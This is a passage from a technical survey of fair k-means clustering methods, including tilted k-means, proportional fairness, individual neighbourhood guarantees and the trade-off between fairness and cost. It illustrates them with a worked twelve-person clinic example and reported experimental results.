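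On four of the data sets, they set t to 0.1 and compared both versions of tilted k-means with the five fair methods. The table gives the best result from those five methods on each measure, followed by the result of the fast tilted version.

| Data | Average cost | Variance of costs within clusters | Largest distance within a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.144 / 0.127 | 0.0210 / 0.0201 | 0.75 / 0.64 |
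| Abalone | 0.220 / 0.209 | 0.049 / 0.027 | 1.42 / 1.25 |
| Handwritten digits | 597 / 400 | 19.7 / 2.7 | 34.3 / 27.3 |
| Wheat seeds | 0.097 / 0.096 | 0.0171 / 0.0163 | 0.58 / 0.55 |

This comparison leaves out plain k-means, which matters a great deal on the iris data. The furthest member of a typical iris cluster is 0.64 from its centre, so at t = 0.1 it weighs only 4% more than a flower at the centre. The tilted centres must therefore be almost the same as ordinary k-means centres. Most of the advantage probably arises because the rival methods optimise a different objective and can only use existing records as centres. The team did include plain k-means on the five location data sets, where it always had the lowest total cost, but its furthest members were further from their centres than under tilted k-means.

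In an earlier version of the work, *Efficient k-means with Individual Fairness via Exponential Tilting* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), tilted k-means took 4 seconds to cluster 10,000 census records, while two of the rival methods took 251 and 10,693 seconds. The rivals store the distance between every pair of people and ran out of memory at 90,000 records. Tilted k-means clustered 5 million US mortgage records in about 32 minutes. In the 2026 experiments, the fast version took about as long as plain k-means, so the large speedups are only over other fair methods.

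Mortgage records include the applicants' race and sex, but the team used the records only to measure speed and memory. None of its experiments shows whether tilting narrows a gap between groups.

### Choosing t

The 2024 experiments are the closest thing to guidance on which value to use. On eight data sets, values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 gave a lower total cost than the other fair methods, but 0.2 was too large on two of the data sets. The 2026 paper uses 0.1 for its main comparisons and 10 for its maps.

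The effect of a given t depends on the scale of the data, because t multiplies a squared distance. With handwritten digits, which have 784 features, costs are in the hundreds. At t = 0.1, the furthest record in a typical cluster weighs about 10¹⁵ times as much as one with the average cost, but the same t barely changes the clustering of iris flowers. The team standardises each feature first, but the same t can still have very different effects. If the positions of the twelve people were standardised, they would be divided by 10.6 kilometres, and t = 0.1 would then move the first clinic by about 5 metres.

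A better guide is t multiplied by the average cost under plain k-means. When this product is far below 1, tilting changes very little, and when it is far above 1, the furthest member of each cluster largely determines where the centre goes. The analyst can try several values of t between these extremes and keep the largest one that doesn't raise the total cost too much. In the example, limiting the increase to 5% allows t to be about 0.23. The average cost is then 4.2 for A and 7.35 for B, so the gap is about half its original size.

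### Representativity fairness

Deepak P and Abraham (2020), in *Representativity Fairness in Clustering*, consider a different use of clusters. An employer with too many job applications to read sorts them into clusters, reads one representative application from each, and applies the same decision to the whole cluster. The decision is less suitable for applicants who differ more from the representative. Representativity fairness means that everyone in the population, not only people in the same cluster, is about equally close to their representative.

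They measure it by the variance of the distances, by the largest distance, and by an index from computer networking,

(Σ distance)² / (n × Σ distance²),

which equals 1 when all distances are the same. For the twelve people, the index is 0.80 under plain k-means and 0.96 with the clinics at 2 and 23. Since equal distances can also be equally long, the index must accompany the average distance.

Their algorithm minimises

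Σ cost + λ₁ × Σ cost² + λ₂ × (largest cost).

The second term penalises high costs more than proportionately, and the third concerns only the worst-served person. To make the third term smooth, they replace the largest cost with (1/φ) × log Σ exp(φ × cost), where φ is a positive constant. This has nearly the same form as the tilted objective, but it covers the whole population at once. Each centre is again a weighted mean, and a person's weight is

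1 + 2λ₁ × cost + λ₂ × exp(φ × cost) / Σ exp(φ × cost).

Every term of the objective rises with a person's own cost, so each person is always assigned to the nearest centre. With the paper's settings (λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = n/10 and φ = 3), the clinics in the twelve-person example would be at 1.6 and 23, with an average cost of 4.2 for A and 7.4 for B.

Deepak P and Abraham tested the method on five data sets, none of which describes people: iris flowers, yeast proteins, wireless signals, medieval handwriting and printed letters. They report that it improved the largest distance by an average of 47% over the best competing method. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the handwriting data, where the largest distance fell from 43.0 to 14.3. On the other four data sets, it fell by 0% to 13%. The average distance was about 5% higher than under plain k-means.

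They expect the method to help minorities because they believe that people with few others like them in the data often belong to minority groups. They left testing this to future work. Their expectation is plausible for a small group with distinctive features, but the second town shows that it can't be assumed.

### Distributionally robust k-means

The data may not represent the people whom the centres will serve. To protect against this, Malik, Kargin and Hassibi's *Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering* considers every population that could result if the people in the data moved a root-mean-square distance of at most w. This set of populations is called a Wasserstein ball. The method chooses the centres that minimise the average cost for the worst population in the set.

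The most harmful movement pushes each point directly away from its centre, in proportion to its distance from that centre. If the push would carry a point across the boundary between two clusters, the method stops it at the boundary and divides it between the two. The new centres are the means of the pushed positions.

This does not help group B. If w is 1 kilometre, the worst push moves each person 45% farther from their clinic. The six people at 0 move to −0.45 and the two at 4 move to 5.34, but the mean of the eight is still 1. The same happens at the second clinic. For any w up to about 6 kilometres, an algorithm that starts from the plain k-means centres stays there, and B's average cost remains 9.

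The paper guarantees that the average cost in any population within the ball is at most (w + √μ)², where μ is the average cost in the data. This applies to B if we treat the group as a population of its own. Turning the whole town's distribution of positions into B's takes a root-mean-square movement of 9.7 kilometres, so B's average cost is at most about 143. This limit is much weaker than the 15 given by the average bound in the previous section, which uses only the size of the group. Working out the 9.7 kilometres also requires the group labels.

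The limit is so weak because the ball allows people to be moved to places where there is no data. A group consists of people already in the data, so changing people's weights, as Hashimoto and colleagues do, describes a group much better than moving them.

The experiments are consistent with this. The team added noise to a few records and counted how many of these artificial outliers ended up among the records furthest from their centres. On 500 images of handwritten digits, the method found all of them, compared with 96% for a version of k-means that trims distant records and 46% for k-means++. With 1,000 images and 20 clusters, trimming did better, finding 98% to the method's 89%. A high score means that unusual records stay far from every centre, which is useful for finding errors, but a small group with unusual features needs a centre nearby.

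### When the distant point is a mistake

Tilted k-means has the opposite weakness, because it moves centres towards distant records even when they are errors. Suppose the town has 12,000 people in the same proportions as the example, and a clerk records one person who lives at kilometre 4 as living at kilometre 40. With the second clinic at kilometre 23, the table compares the weight of this record with that of a person living 3 kilometres from the clinic. It also shows where the second clinic ends up.

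| Method | Weight of the wrong record | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain k-means | 1 | 23.0 |
| Worst-share cost, minimum group share 1/3 | 1 | 23.0 |
| Representativity fairness | 94 | 23.1 |
| Tilted k-means, t = 0.1 | 1.4 trillion | 28.2 |

One error in 12,000 records moves the tilted clinic by more than 5 kilometres, and the 2,000 people at kilometre 20 must travel 8.2 kilometres instead of 3. This happens because the weights grow exponentially with the cost. Weights that grew in proportion to it would do far less damage. Hashimoto's method is less sensitive to such errors. Barrainkua and colleagues describe a version of it that counts only the losses above a threshold, with weights that rise in proportion to the excess.

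DORO leaves out the most distant records, but this can remove the people who need help. If trimming removed the two people at kilometre 4 in the twelve-person example, the first clinic would move to 0. Their cost would rise from 9 to 16, and B's average from 9 to 12.5.

**Limiting how far the worst case can depart from the data.** Barrainkua and colleagues do this for classification. They transform each person's features into sine and cosine waves of many frequencies. The worst case can be any population in which each wave's average value stays within a set tolerance of its average in the data. Low-frequency waves capture broad patterns and high-frequency waves capture noise, so leaving out the highest frequencies makes the worst case more realistic. The analyst can tune the tolerance and the frequencies without group labels.

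They tested the method on predicting employment and income in 20 US states, with groups defined by race and by race and sex together. Its accuracy for the worst-served group was the highest on average and varied least between states, even compared with methods that used the labels. Accuracy for the most vulnerable groups rose by up to 20% to 40%, while overall accuracy fell by 1% to 4% compared with the most accurate classifier.

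This idea would be harder to use in clustering, because a limit that excludes errors can also exclude real groups. Suppose position is the only feature, and the worst case must keep the average position close to the true average of 8.3. Barrainkua and colleagues' rule for setting the tolerance would allow a difference of at most 3.1 kilometres here. The average position in group B is 15, so no permitted worst case could consist of B alone. In a larger town with the same proportions, the tolerance would be even smaller. Such a limit rules out groups whose features differ from the majority's, which are the groups k-means tends to serve badly.

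If each group must contain at least 1/3 of the people, the wrong record is one of the 4,000 worst-served people, who all have the same weight, so it can hardly move the clinic. But if ten people really did live at kilometre 40, the minimum share would have to be lowered to 1/1,200 to cover them, and ten typing errors could then make up the entire worst-served group.

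## Guarantees for every large enough group

The methods described so far protect whoever is far from a centre. Another family of attribute-blind methods protects any group of people that is large enough and whose members would all gain from the same new centre. A few records with typing errors have little influence on these methods because they are too few to form such a group.

### Proportional fairness

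Dividing k centres equally among n people gives one centre to every n/k people. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to define a clustering as proportional if no group of at least n/k people can find another site that is closer to each of them than their current centre. A group that can find one is a blocking coalition. Economists call the outcomes that no coalition can block the "core", so later papers often say that a proportional clustering is "in the core".

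Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Group Fairness for Clustering*, illustrate the rule with a government building 11 parks. A dense city has 10,000 residents. Ten small suburbs have 100 residents each and are about 10 kilometres from one another and 500 from the city. K-means puts one park in the city and one in each suburb. Under the proportional rule, every 1,000 people can claim a park, so the city gets ten and the suburbs share one.

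The rule covers every group that makes up at least 1/k of the data, where k is the number of clusters, so it doesn't need group labels and the analyst doesn't choose a separate minimum group share.

In the twelve-person example, n/k is 6. Plain k-means puts the clinics at 1 and 23, and the six people at 0 can object because a clinic at 0 would be closer to all of them. They live 1 kilometre from a clinic, but the rule depends only on whether they could all do better. Clinics at 0 and 23 are proportional. The other six people can't object together, because no site is less than 4 kilometres from the people at 4 and also less than 3 from those at 20 and 26. Group A's average cost falls from 3 to 2.25, while B's rises from 9 to 12.5. The gap grows from 6 to about 10 because the six people who could object all belong to A, and B's four members are too few to object on their own.

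### Greedy capture

Chen and colleagues give a simple algorithm, greedy capture, which comes close to a proportional clustering:

1. Draw a circle of radius zero around every possible site for a centre, and let all the circles grow at the same speed.
2. When a circle contains at least n/k unassigned people, open a centre there and assign them to it.
3. Let the circles around open centres keep growing, and assign any unassigned person they reach to that centre.
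4. Stop when everyone has a centre, then let each person switch to the nearest open one.

The algorithm opens at most k centres, because it assigns n/k people to each centre when it opens. It guarantees that no coalition can find a site more than 1 + √2, or about 2.41, times closer to every member. To prove this, suppose a coalition prefers a site y, and let r be the distance from y to its furthest member. If every member were still unassigned when the circles reached radius r, the algorithm would have opened a centre at y. Some member i must therefore have a centre x within distance r.

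Let z be r divided by the distance from i to y. Moving to y brings i closer by a factor of at most z. By the triangle inequality, the furthest member's distance from x is at most 2r plus the distance from i to y, so the move brings that member closer by a factor of at most 2 + 1/z. For at least one of the two, the factor is therefore at most the smaller of z and 2 + 1/z, which is largest when they are equal, at z = 1 + √2.

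In the twelve-person example, greedy capture opens a clinic at 0 immediately. When the circles reach radius 4, the people at kilometre 4 join that clinic. The remaining four people are too few to open another, so they eventually join it too. With everyone sharing one clinic, group B's average cost is 346. The six people who don't live at 0 would all gain from a clinic at kilometre 7, but those at 4 would travel 3 kilometres instead of 4, an improvement well within the permitted factor.

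An analyst should therefore use any centres the algorithm leaves unused. Extra centres can't create a blocking coalition, because they never increase anyone's distance. Placing the second clinic at 23 minimises the total cost. In a test by Li and colleagues with 1,000 artificial points and k = 10, their greedy algorithm left six centres unused. They then divided the ten centres among the preliminary clusters in proportion to population and ran k-means++ inside each one. The three natural clusters, with about 20%, 30% and 50% of the points, received 2, 3 and 5 centres. Running k-means++ on all the points at once gave them 4, 3 and 3.

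### When no proportional clustering exists

Greedy capture only approximates the rule because some data sets have no proportional clustering. Chen and colleagues prove this with two distant towns, each with three residents and three possible sites, and three centres for both towns together. At least one town gets no more than one centre. The distances in each town are:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
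|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Second resident | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Third resident | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Any two people can claim a centre. Wherever the town's centre is, two residents could halve their distance by moving to another site. If it is at site 1, the first and second residents could do this by moving to site 3. If it is at site 3, the first and third could move to site 2, and if it is at site 2, the second and third could move to site 1.

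This left the best possible guarantee somewhere between 2 and 2.41. In *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*, Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026) used a computer search to raise the lower figure to 2.1508, but their data sets don't allow a centre at every person's location. K-means does, and the same researchers proved in *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (2026) that a factor of 2 is always achievable when centres can be placed at all of these locations. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol produced the proof, which the researchers checked and rewrote. The proof shows that such a clustering exists but gives no fast way to find it.

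Micha and Shah showed in 2020 that greedy capture achieves a factor of 2 for straight-line distances if centres can be anywhere. The new theorem strengthens the guarantee by covering every set of more than n/(k + 1) people. In the twelve-person example, that means more than four people, so the theorem does not cover group B, which has exactly four.

### The effect on k-means cost

A proportional clustering can have a much higher total cost than a k-means clustering. Suppose two people live at kilometre 0, two at 1, one at −1,000 and one at 1,000, and there are three clinics. K-means puts one clinic at 0.5 and one beside each remote person, for a total cost of 1. Under the proportional rule, the pairs at 0 and 1 can each claim a clinic, which leaves one clinic for the two remote people. One of them must then travel at least 999 kilometres, so the total cost is at least 998,001.

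Chen and colleagues measured the conflict on three data sets by comparing k-means++ with greedy capture and a heuristic called local capture. Local capture looks for a blocking coalition, opens the centre that coalition prefers and closes the centre with the fewest people.

- **Iris flowers.** K-means++ and local capture always found a proportional clustering, at similar k-means cost.
- **Diabetes patients.** The data describe 768 people. Local capture always came within a factor of 1.01 of proportionality, and k-means++ sometimes did worse. The k-means costs differed, but generally by less than a factor of ten.
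- **Network connections.** The two methods differed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 both in proportionality and in k-means cost. Chen and colleagues suspect that extreme outliers were responsible.

On the network data, a few extra centres resolved much of the conflict between low k-means cost and proportionality. For k up to 10, at most three were enough to bring the k-means cost within 1.5 times that of k-means++ and the proportionality factor within 1.2 times that of local capture.

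Anyone who has the features can also audit an existing clustering for proportionality. For each possible site, the auditor divides each person's current distance by their distance to that site and takes the (n/k)-th largest ratio. The largest of these values across sites is the clustering's proportionality factor. A random sample of people gives an approximate answer. Measuring the gap between groups still requires labels.

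### Core fairness

The proportional rule does not depend on how much each person gains or loses. Clinics at 0 and 4 also satisfy it in the twelve-person example, although the people at 20 and 26 must travel 16 and 22 kilometres. Those four people need two allies to object, but the others have no reason to join them because they already have a clinic at their own location.

Li and colleagues therefore allow a set of at least n/k people to object if a new site would reduce their *total* distance. The members who gain could then compensate those who lose. They call this stricter standard core fairness. With clinics at 0 and 4, the four eastern residents and the two people at 4 travel 76 kilometres in total. A clinic at 20 would cut this to 44, so the six can object. Clinics at 0 and 23 satisfy core fairness, but B's average cost is still 12.5.

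Core fairness is harder to approximate. If a set can object only when it would reduce its total distance by some factor, the factor needed can grow with the square root of the number of people, even when everyone is on a line. A constant factor is enough if an objecting set must also be larger. For example, there is always a clustering in which no set of 2n/k people can cut its total distance by more than a factor of five.

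On the locations of 6,014 app users in Joensuu, Finland, with k = 10, Li and colleagues' refined algorithm had a distance factor of 1.45, compared with 1.67 for k-means++. Its k-means cost was 42% higher than that of k-means++.

### Clusters without centres, and mixed preferences

Sometimes people care about the other members of their cluster, not about a centre. Caragiannis, Micha and Shah (2024), in *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering*, give the example of organisations that train a shared model with partners whose data resemble their own. They measure a person's loss by the average or maximum distance to the other members, and let any n/k people object if they would all prefer to form a cluster together.

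Here, greedy capture must be modified so that a cluster stops growing once it has formed, because adding a distant point would make the cluster worse for its existing members. This version guarantees a factor of 2 for the maximum distance, but its guarantee for the average distance weakens as clusters get larger. Caragiannis and colleagues asked whether an exact solution always exists for the maximum distance, and *The Core in Max-Loss Non-Centroid Clustering Can Be Empty* (2025) showed that it doesn't.

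They also studied a weaker standard, fully justified representation. A set can object only if each member would be better off in the new cluster than the set's best-off member is now. A clustering that meets this standard exactly always exists, whatever people's preferences, and greedy capture quickly finds one that meets it approximately. On three real data sets, greedy capture was considerably fairer than k-means++ by both standards, but did modestly worse on the usual clustering objectives.

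Cookson, Shah and Yu (2026) combine the two kinds of preference in *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering*. For example, students may care about both their project topic (the centre) and their teammates. A clustering within a factor of 3 always exists, and a fast algorithm is guaranteed to find one within a factor of about 6.5. These results help with forming tutor groups or project teams, but they do not limit a group's k-means cost.

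### A centre in your neighbourhood

Guarantees can also apply to each person individually. *A Center in Your Neighborhood* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2019) introduced the neighbourhood standard followed by the methods that compete with tilted k-means. Each person should have a centre within their neighbourhood radius, which is the radius of the smallest circle around them that contains at least n/k people, including themselves. If the centres are hospitals, a city dweller can expect one nearby, while someone in a sparsely populated area must accept a longer journey. Researchers call this individual fairness, although the tilted k-means paper uses the same term for roughly equal distances within a cluster.

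The algorithm works as follows:

1. Calculate everyone's neighbourhood radius.
2. Among the people still on the list, choose the one with the smallest radius and open a centre where they live.
3. Remove everyone whose circle overlaps or touches that person's circle, which means that their distance to the new centre is at most the sum of the two radii.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

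The circles around the chosen people don't overlap, and each contains at least n/k people, so there are at most k centres. Everyone else is no farther from some centre than the sum of their own radius and the centre's. The centre's radius is no larger than theirs, so each person has a centre within twice their neighbourhood radius. For some kinds of distance, no algorithm can promise a factor below 2, and in the plane none can promise a factor below √2. For example, if there are four centres and three small squares, far apart and with a person at each corner, one square gets at most one centre. Someone in that square is at least a diagonal away from the nearest centre, while their neighbourhood radius is only one side.

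On a line, a factor of 1 is always possible. Opening a centre at every (n/k)-th person from the left achieves it, because the n/k people nearest to anyone always include someone at a centre.

Jung and colleagues placed 100 centres among 537,514 addresses in Fairfax County, Virginia, and 370,776 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A refined version of their algorithm kept every address within 1.34 times its neighbourhood radius of a centre in both counties, compared with 1.46 and 1.57 for k-means. But its k-means cost was 59% higher in Fairfax and 73% higher in Allegheny. The longest journey to a centre in Fairfax rose from 5.7 to 10.0 kilometres. Such journeys are in the most sparsely populated areas, so the method may increase the cost for a minority that lives mainly in the countryside.

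### Adding k-means cost to the neighbourhood guarantee

Later methods are designed to keep total cost low while limiting how far each person's distance can exceed their radius. *Individual Fairness for k-Clustering* (2020) uses local search, which swaps one centre for another when the swap lowers the cost. Compared with the method of Jung and colleagues, it reduced the k-means cost by a factor of 2.93 on diabetes records, 2.32 on bank records and 1.73 on census records. The fairness factor was worse by 1.14, 1.85 and 1.48, respectively.

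*A Scalable Algorithm for Individually Fair K-means Clustering* (Bateni, Epasto and colleagues, 2024) makes local search fast enough for large data sets. Its algorithm first chooses "anchor" people so that everyone is within three times their own radius of an anchor whose radius is no larger. It then repeatedly draws a person at random, favouring those far from their centre, and tries replacing an existing centre with one at that person's location. It makes the swap only if the cost falls and every anchor still has a centre within three times the anchor's radius. Adding the two distances shows that everyone has a centre within six times their own radius.

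In practice the factor was much lower, between 1.1 and 3.1 on seven full data sets with k = 10. The largest had 581,012 records, and every run took less than two hours. The older methods could handle only about 4,000 to 25,000 records in an hour. The new method had the lowest k-means cost on all but one of the data sets. On samples of location data, plain k-means left at least one person 60 to 90 times their neighbourhood radius from the nearest centre.

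*Local Search-based Individually Fair Clustering with Outliers* (2025) extends local search to data with outliers. In *Individually Fair Facility Location*, Dabas, Khuller and Maiti (2026) replace the fixed number of centres with an opening cost for each one. They prove that, unless P = NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee a radius factor below 3 while keeping the total cost within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Their algorithm achieves a factor of 3 at no more than 1.725 times the lowest cost. On real data, it served over 99.8% of people within their own radius and everyone within 1.5 times that radius.

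### Both guarantees in the twelve-person example

The neighbourhood radius is 0 km for the people at kilometre 0, 4 km for those at kilometre 4, 16 km for those at kilometre 20 and 22 km for those at kilometre 26. Every clustering in this table except plain k-means satisfies both the proportional rule and the neighbourhood rule exactly.

| Clinics | How they arise | Average cost of A | Average cost of B | Total cost |
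|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 23 | Plain k-means | 3 | 9 | 60 |
| 0 and 23 | Lowest total cost under either rule | 2.25 | 12.5 | 68 |
| 0 and 20 | Algorithm of Jung and colleagues | 0 | 26 | 104 |
| 0 and 26 | Every sixth person, from the left | 9 | 8 | 104 |
| 0 and 4 | Every sixth person, from the right | 64 | 242 | 1,480 |

The direction of counting determines whether the eastern residents have a clinic nearby. Both rules fix one clinic at 0 but allow the other to be almost anywhere. This is because the four people at 20 and 26 are too few to object and have large neighbourhood radii. Group A has the lower cost in most of these clusterings.

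Even knowing the labels would help little within these rules. With one clinic at 0, the lowest possible worst-group cost is about 8.1, with the other at 25.7. The socially fair centres reduce it to 5.4, but they put the first clinic at 1.5, and the six people at 0 would object.

### When the guarantees protect a group

The guarantees are useful to a protected group that is large and close together. Suppose a group has at least n/k members, all within distance r of a possible site. When the circles in greedy capture reach radius r, either a centre has opened at that site or some member already has a centre within r. Everyone in the group is then within 3r of an open centre, so the group's average cost is at most 9r². With the algorithm of Jung and colleagues, each member's neighbourhood radius is at most 2r, so the distance is at most 4r and the average cost at most 16r². If the group lives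 in one dense city district, or consists of patients with very similar measurements, r is small and the guarantee is strong, and it doesn't require group labels.

Small groups have no such guarantee. Suppose, in the 11-park example, that the protected group lives in one of the ten suburbs. K-means gives that suburb its own park, but under proportional fairness the ten suburbs share one, and the group may have to travel 10 kilometres. Adding clusters lowers the size threshold, but slowly. In the census income records that Martinez and colleagues used, Black people made up 9.6% and would need at least 11 clusters to qualify for the guarantee on their own. Asian and Pacific Islander people made up 2.9% and would need at least 35.

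A group large enough to object may still have no grounds to do so if its members are scattered. With three clinics in the twelve-person example, four people are enough to object, and B has four members. But two live at 4 and two at 26, so a single new clinic could help all four only if the current journeys from the two places added up to more than 22 kilometres. With clinics at 0, 20 and 26, they add up to 4 kilometres. These clinics therefore satisfy both rules, with an average cost of 0 for A and 8 for B.

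Almost any data set about people has enough women for them to claim a center, but their features usually overlap heavily with men's. A center that suits n/k women better will often suit many men better too, so meeting such claims need not narrow the 15% gap that Ghadiri and colleagues found.

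## Weighing fairness against total cost and checking the result

The best k-means clustering has the lowest possible total cost, so a method that narrows the cost gap between groups can't lower the total and usually raises it. An analyst has to decide how large a rise to accept and then check that the narrower gap is real.

### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the ratio of the fair clustering's total cost to the lowest total cost possible without a fairness rule. It is 1 when the fairness rule doesn't raise the total cost. For the socially fair centres in the twelve-person example, it is 65/60, or about 1.08.

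Papers calculate the price of fairness on different scales. *Fair Clustering Under a Bounded Cost* takes the square root of the total squared distance before dividing, which turns 1.08 into 1.04. A price of 1.5 on that scale is 2.25 on the scale of squared distances. On real data, nobody can quickly find the lowest total cost, so researchers divide by the cost of a k-means++ run instead. A poor run makes the calculated price too low. The price can even fall below 1, as it did on the student performance records that Zhou and colleagues repaired.

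A single price of fairness for the whole population also doesn't show how the change in cost differs between groups. Dickerson and colleagues observe that researchers almost never measure the rise in cost separately for each group. In the example, A's average cost rises from 3 to 5.4, a price of 1.8, while B's falls from 9 to 5.4, a price of 0.6.

### Tracing the trade-off

Fair-Lloyd does a line search for the value of γ (the weight on A's average cost) at which the two groups' costs are equal. An analyst could also choose a compromise, using any γ between that value and the one that corresponds to plain k-means.

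| γ | Cost of A | Cost of B | Overall average | Gap | Price of fairness | Rise in A's cost for each unit off B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 (plain k-means) | 3.00 | 9.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 4.07 | 7.14 | 5.10 | 3.07 | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| 0.55 | 4.96 | 5.94 | 5.29 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| 0.526 (socially fair) | 5.41 | 5.41 | 5.41 | 0 | 1.08 | 0.90 |

Halving the gap costs about 2% and closing it costs about 8%, so the second half is three times as expensive as the first.

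The last column shows why. For a given γ, the centres minimise γ × cost(A) + (1 − γ) × cost(B), so moving them slightly barely changes this sum. Taking one unit off B's average cost therefore adds about (1 − γ)/γ to A's, which is half a unit at the plain k-means centres. Group A has twice as many members as B, so the first small step barely changes the total cost. At the socially fair centres, taking one unit off B's average lowers the total for its four members by 4 but raises the total for A's eight members by 7.2.

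Adding a penalty for the worst-off group instead, as *UniFair* does, gives points on the same curve. In the example, a penalty weight of 0.11 gives the second row and 0.21 the third.

### A limit on the price for group costs, and none for mixing

The price of socially fair clustering has an upper limit that an analyst can calculate before changing anything. Under the socially fair centres, the overall average cost can't exceed the worst group's average. The worst group's average is in turn no higher than it was under plain k-means, because the socially fair centres make it as low as possible. The price is therefore at most

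worst group average cost under plain k-means / overall average cost under plain k-means.

In the example this limit is 9/5 = 1.8. In the census records where Ghadiri and colleagues found that women's average cost was up to 15% higher than men's, the limit is below 1.15, and Fair-Lloyd raised the total cost by at most 2.2%. The limit for a group with share s of the population is at most 1/s, so socially fair clustering can raise the total cost by a large factor only when a group is very small.

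Proportional mixing has no such limit, as *Fair Clustering Under a Bounded Cost* points out. Suppose one village has two members of A, at kilometres 0 and 1 along a road, another has two members of B, at kilometres D and D + 1, and there are two clinics to place. Plain k-means puts a clinic in each village, for a total cost of 1 however far apart the villages are. If each clinic must serve equal numbers of A and B, the lowest total cost is D². That is 100 times the plain k-means cost if the villages are 10 kilometres apart, and 10,000 times if they are 100 kilometres apart.

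Total cost can also jump as the required mixing increases. Mantuano and colleagues control the mixture with one tolerance between 0 and 1. Each cluster's balance (the smaller group's head count divided by the larger group's) must be at least (1 − tolerance) times the balance of the whole population, which is 0.5 for the twelve people. Only three clusterings of these people are worth considering, because every other one is no better mixed than one of the three and costs at least as much.

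| Lowest balance in any cluster | Smallest tolerance that allows it | Total cost | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (plain k-means) | 0.33 | 60 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 482 | 8 |
| 0.50 (exact mixing) | 0 | 604 | 10 |

The middle clustering sends one of the six people at kilometre 0 to a clinic at kilometre 18.4. A tolerance of one third does not increase the total cost, but any stricter tolerance multiplies it by at least eight. In a larger town, the total cost would rise more gradually as the tolerance tightened, because the analyst could reassign a smaller fraction of the people at a time.

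### Choosing a cost budget

One way to balance fairness against total cost is to set a maximum acceptable cost and make the clustering as fair as possible within that limit. *Fair Clustering Under a Bounded Cost* gives a legal reason for limiting cost first. Under the disparate impact doctrine, an organisation may keep a clustering with unequal results if it can show that business necessity justifies it.

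The paper applies the idea to proportional mixing. A group's violation is the largest amount by which its share of any cluster falls outside the permitted range. The algorithm minimises either the sum of the groups' violations or the largest of them. As in probabilistic fair clustering, it keeps the centres of an ordinary clustering, assigns people with a linear programme and then rounds the fractional assignments so that each person is in one cluster. But this linear programme checks whether any assignment within the budget achieves a trial violation. To minimise the largest violation, the algorithm repeats this check, halving the range of possible violations each time until it finds the smallest achievable one.

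The final cost can exceed the budget U, but it is at most (2 + α)U, where the ordinary clustering algorithm's cost is at most α times the best possible. Rounding adds at most about 2 divided by the size of the smallest cluster to the smallest achievable violation. In the paper's experiments on two sets of census records, the smallest cluster had 159 people, so rounding could add at most about 1.3 percentage points. With sex as the sensitive attribute, the sum of the violations fell below 0.1, and eventually close to zero, as the budget grew. The same budget produced less fair results when there were more clusters. In tests with five racial groups and with three age groups, some groups needed a larger budget than others before their violations shrank.

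A budget can also be larger than necessary. Zhang and colleagues ran this method with a series of budgets on their census and credit card data, and scored the results by group disutility, their combined measure of distance and mixing. The scores stopped improving once the budget reached 1.5 times the cost of the plain clustering.

For group average costs, the analyst can apply a budget by lowering γ until the total cost reaches the limit. With a 5% budget in the twelve-person example, γ is about 0.56 and the average costs are 4.8 for A and 6.1 for B, a gap of 1.3. Tilted k-means, which does not use the group labels, leaves a gap of about 3.2 with the same budget.

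### Computing the whole frontier

Someone who can't justify a budget in advance may want to see every reasonable option first. One clustering dominates another if it is at least as good on both cost and fairness and better on at least one. The clusterings that no other clustering dominates form the Pareto frontier. The three mixed clusterings of the twelve people are an example.

*The Fairness-Quality Trade-off in Clustering* (Hakim, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) computes this frontier for mixing. The method uses the fact that most measures of mixing depend only on how many members of each group are in each cluster. The paper calls a table of these counts a pattern. With twelve people and two clusters, the first cluster can have 0 to 8 members of A and 0 to 4 of B, so there are 9 × 5 = 45 patterns.

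The algorithm fixes the centres with an ordinary method such as k-means++. It then adds the people one at a time and records the lowest-cost assignment for every pattern. To find this assignment, it tries the newest person in each cluster and looks up the stored cost of the remaining pattern. After adding everyone, it sorts the patterns by cost and discards any that is no fairer than a lower-cost one.

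This takes time proportional to k × n^(l(k − 1)) for n people, k clusters and l groups. With two groups and two clusters, the work grows with the square of the population, which is manageable for a few thousand people. With two groups and ten clusters, it grows with the 18th power. The team therefore tested the method on samples of 1,000 records, mostly with two clusters, drawn from two sets of census data and a week of trips in Boston's bicycle-sharing system. In all three, the last small gains in balance added a lot to the total cost, much like the last step in the γ table.

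Hakim and colleagues also tried to trace the frontier with less computation by running the budget method with a series of budgets. This found few of the points on the frontier, if any. In some cases it returned only the plain clustering, however large the budget. Computing the frontier for fixed centres is much easier, taking only polynomial time, if the aim is equal head counts in every cluster and mixing is measured by the sum of the differences between the two groups' head counts. The method pairs members of opposite groups, assigns each pair to the centre with the lowest combined cost, and leaves a chosen number of people unpaired. This suits groups of similar size. For a target ratio of one to three, finding even the fairest point is NP-complete.

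Faster methods approximate the frontier. Liu and Vicente's *A Stochastic Alternating Balance k-Means Algorithm for Fair Clustering* (2021) works on small random batches of records. On artificial data, the end of its frontier with the lowest k-means objective matched plain k-means. They compared it with a method that adds a weighted fairness term to the objective. On one artificial data set, that method returned the fairest clustering at every weight, so it did not show the trade-off. Mantuano and colleagues also criticise such weights for offering only coarse control, so they set the target balance directly.

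Socially fair clustering has a frontier because an analyst can trade total cost against the worst group's cost, although Hakim and colleagues leave the method out on the grounds that it has one objective and therefore no frontier. For two groups and fixed clusters, varying γ gives the whole frontier from a single pass through the data.

### What it costs the people who change clusters

Total cost doesn't show how many people a fairness method sends to a different cluster. Karra, Vardakas and colleagues, in *How Much Does Cluster Fairness Cost?*, propose three measures of this disruption:

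- **Change in structure.** They calculate the normalised mutual information between the old and new clusterings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if knowing someone's old cluster tells you nothing about their new one. The cost is 1 minus this number.
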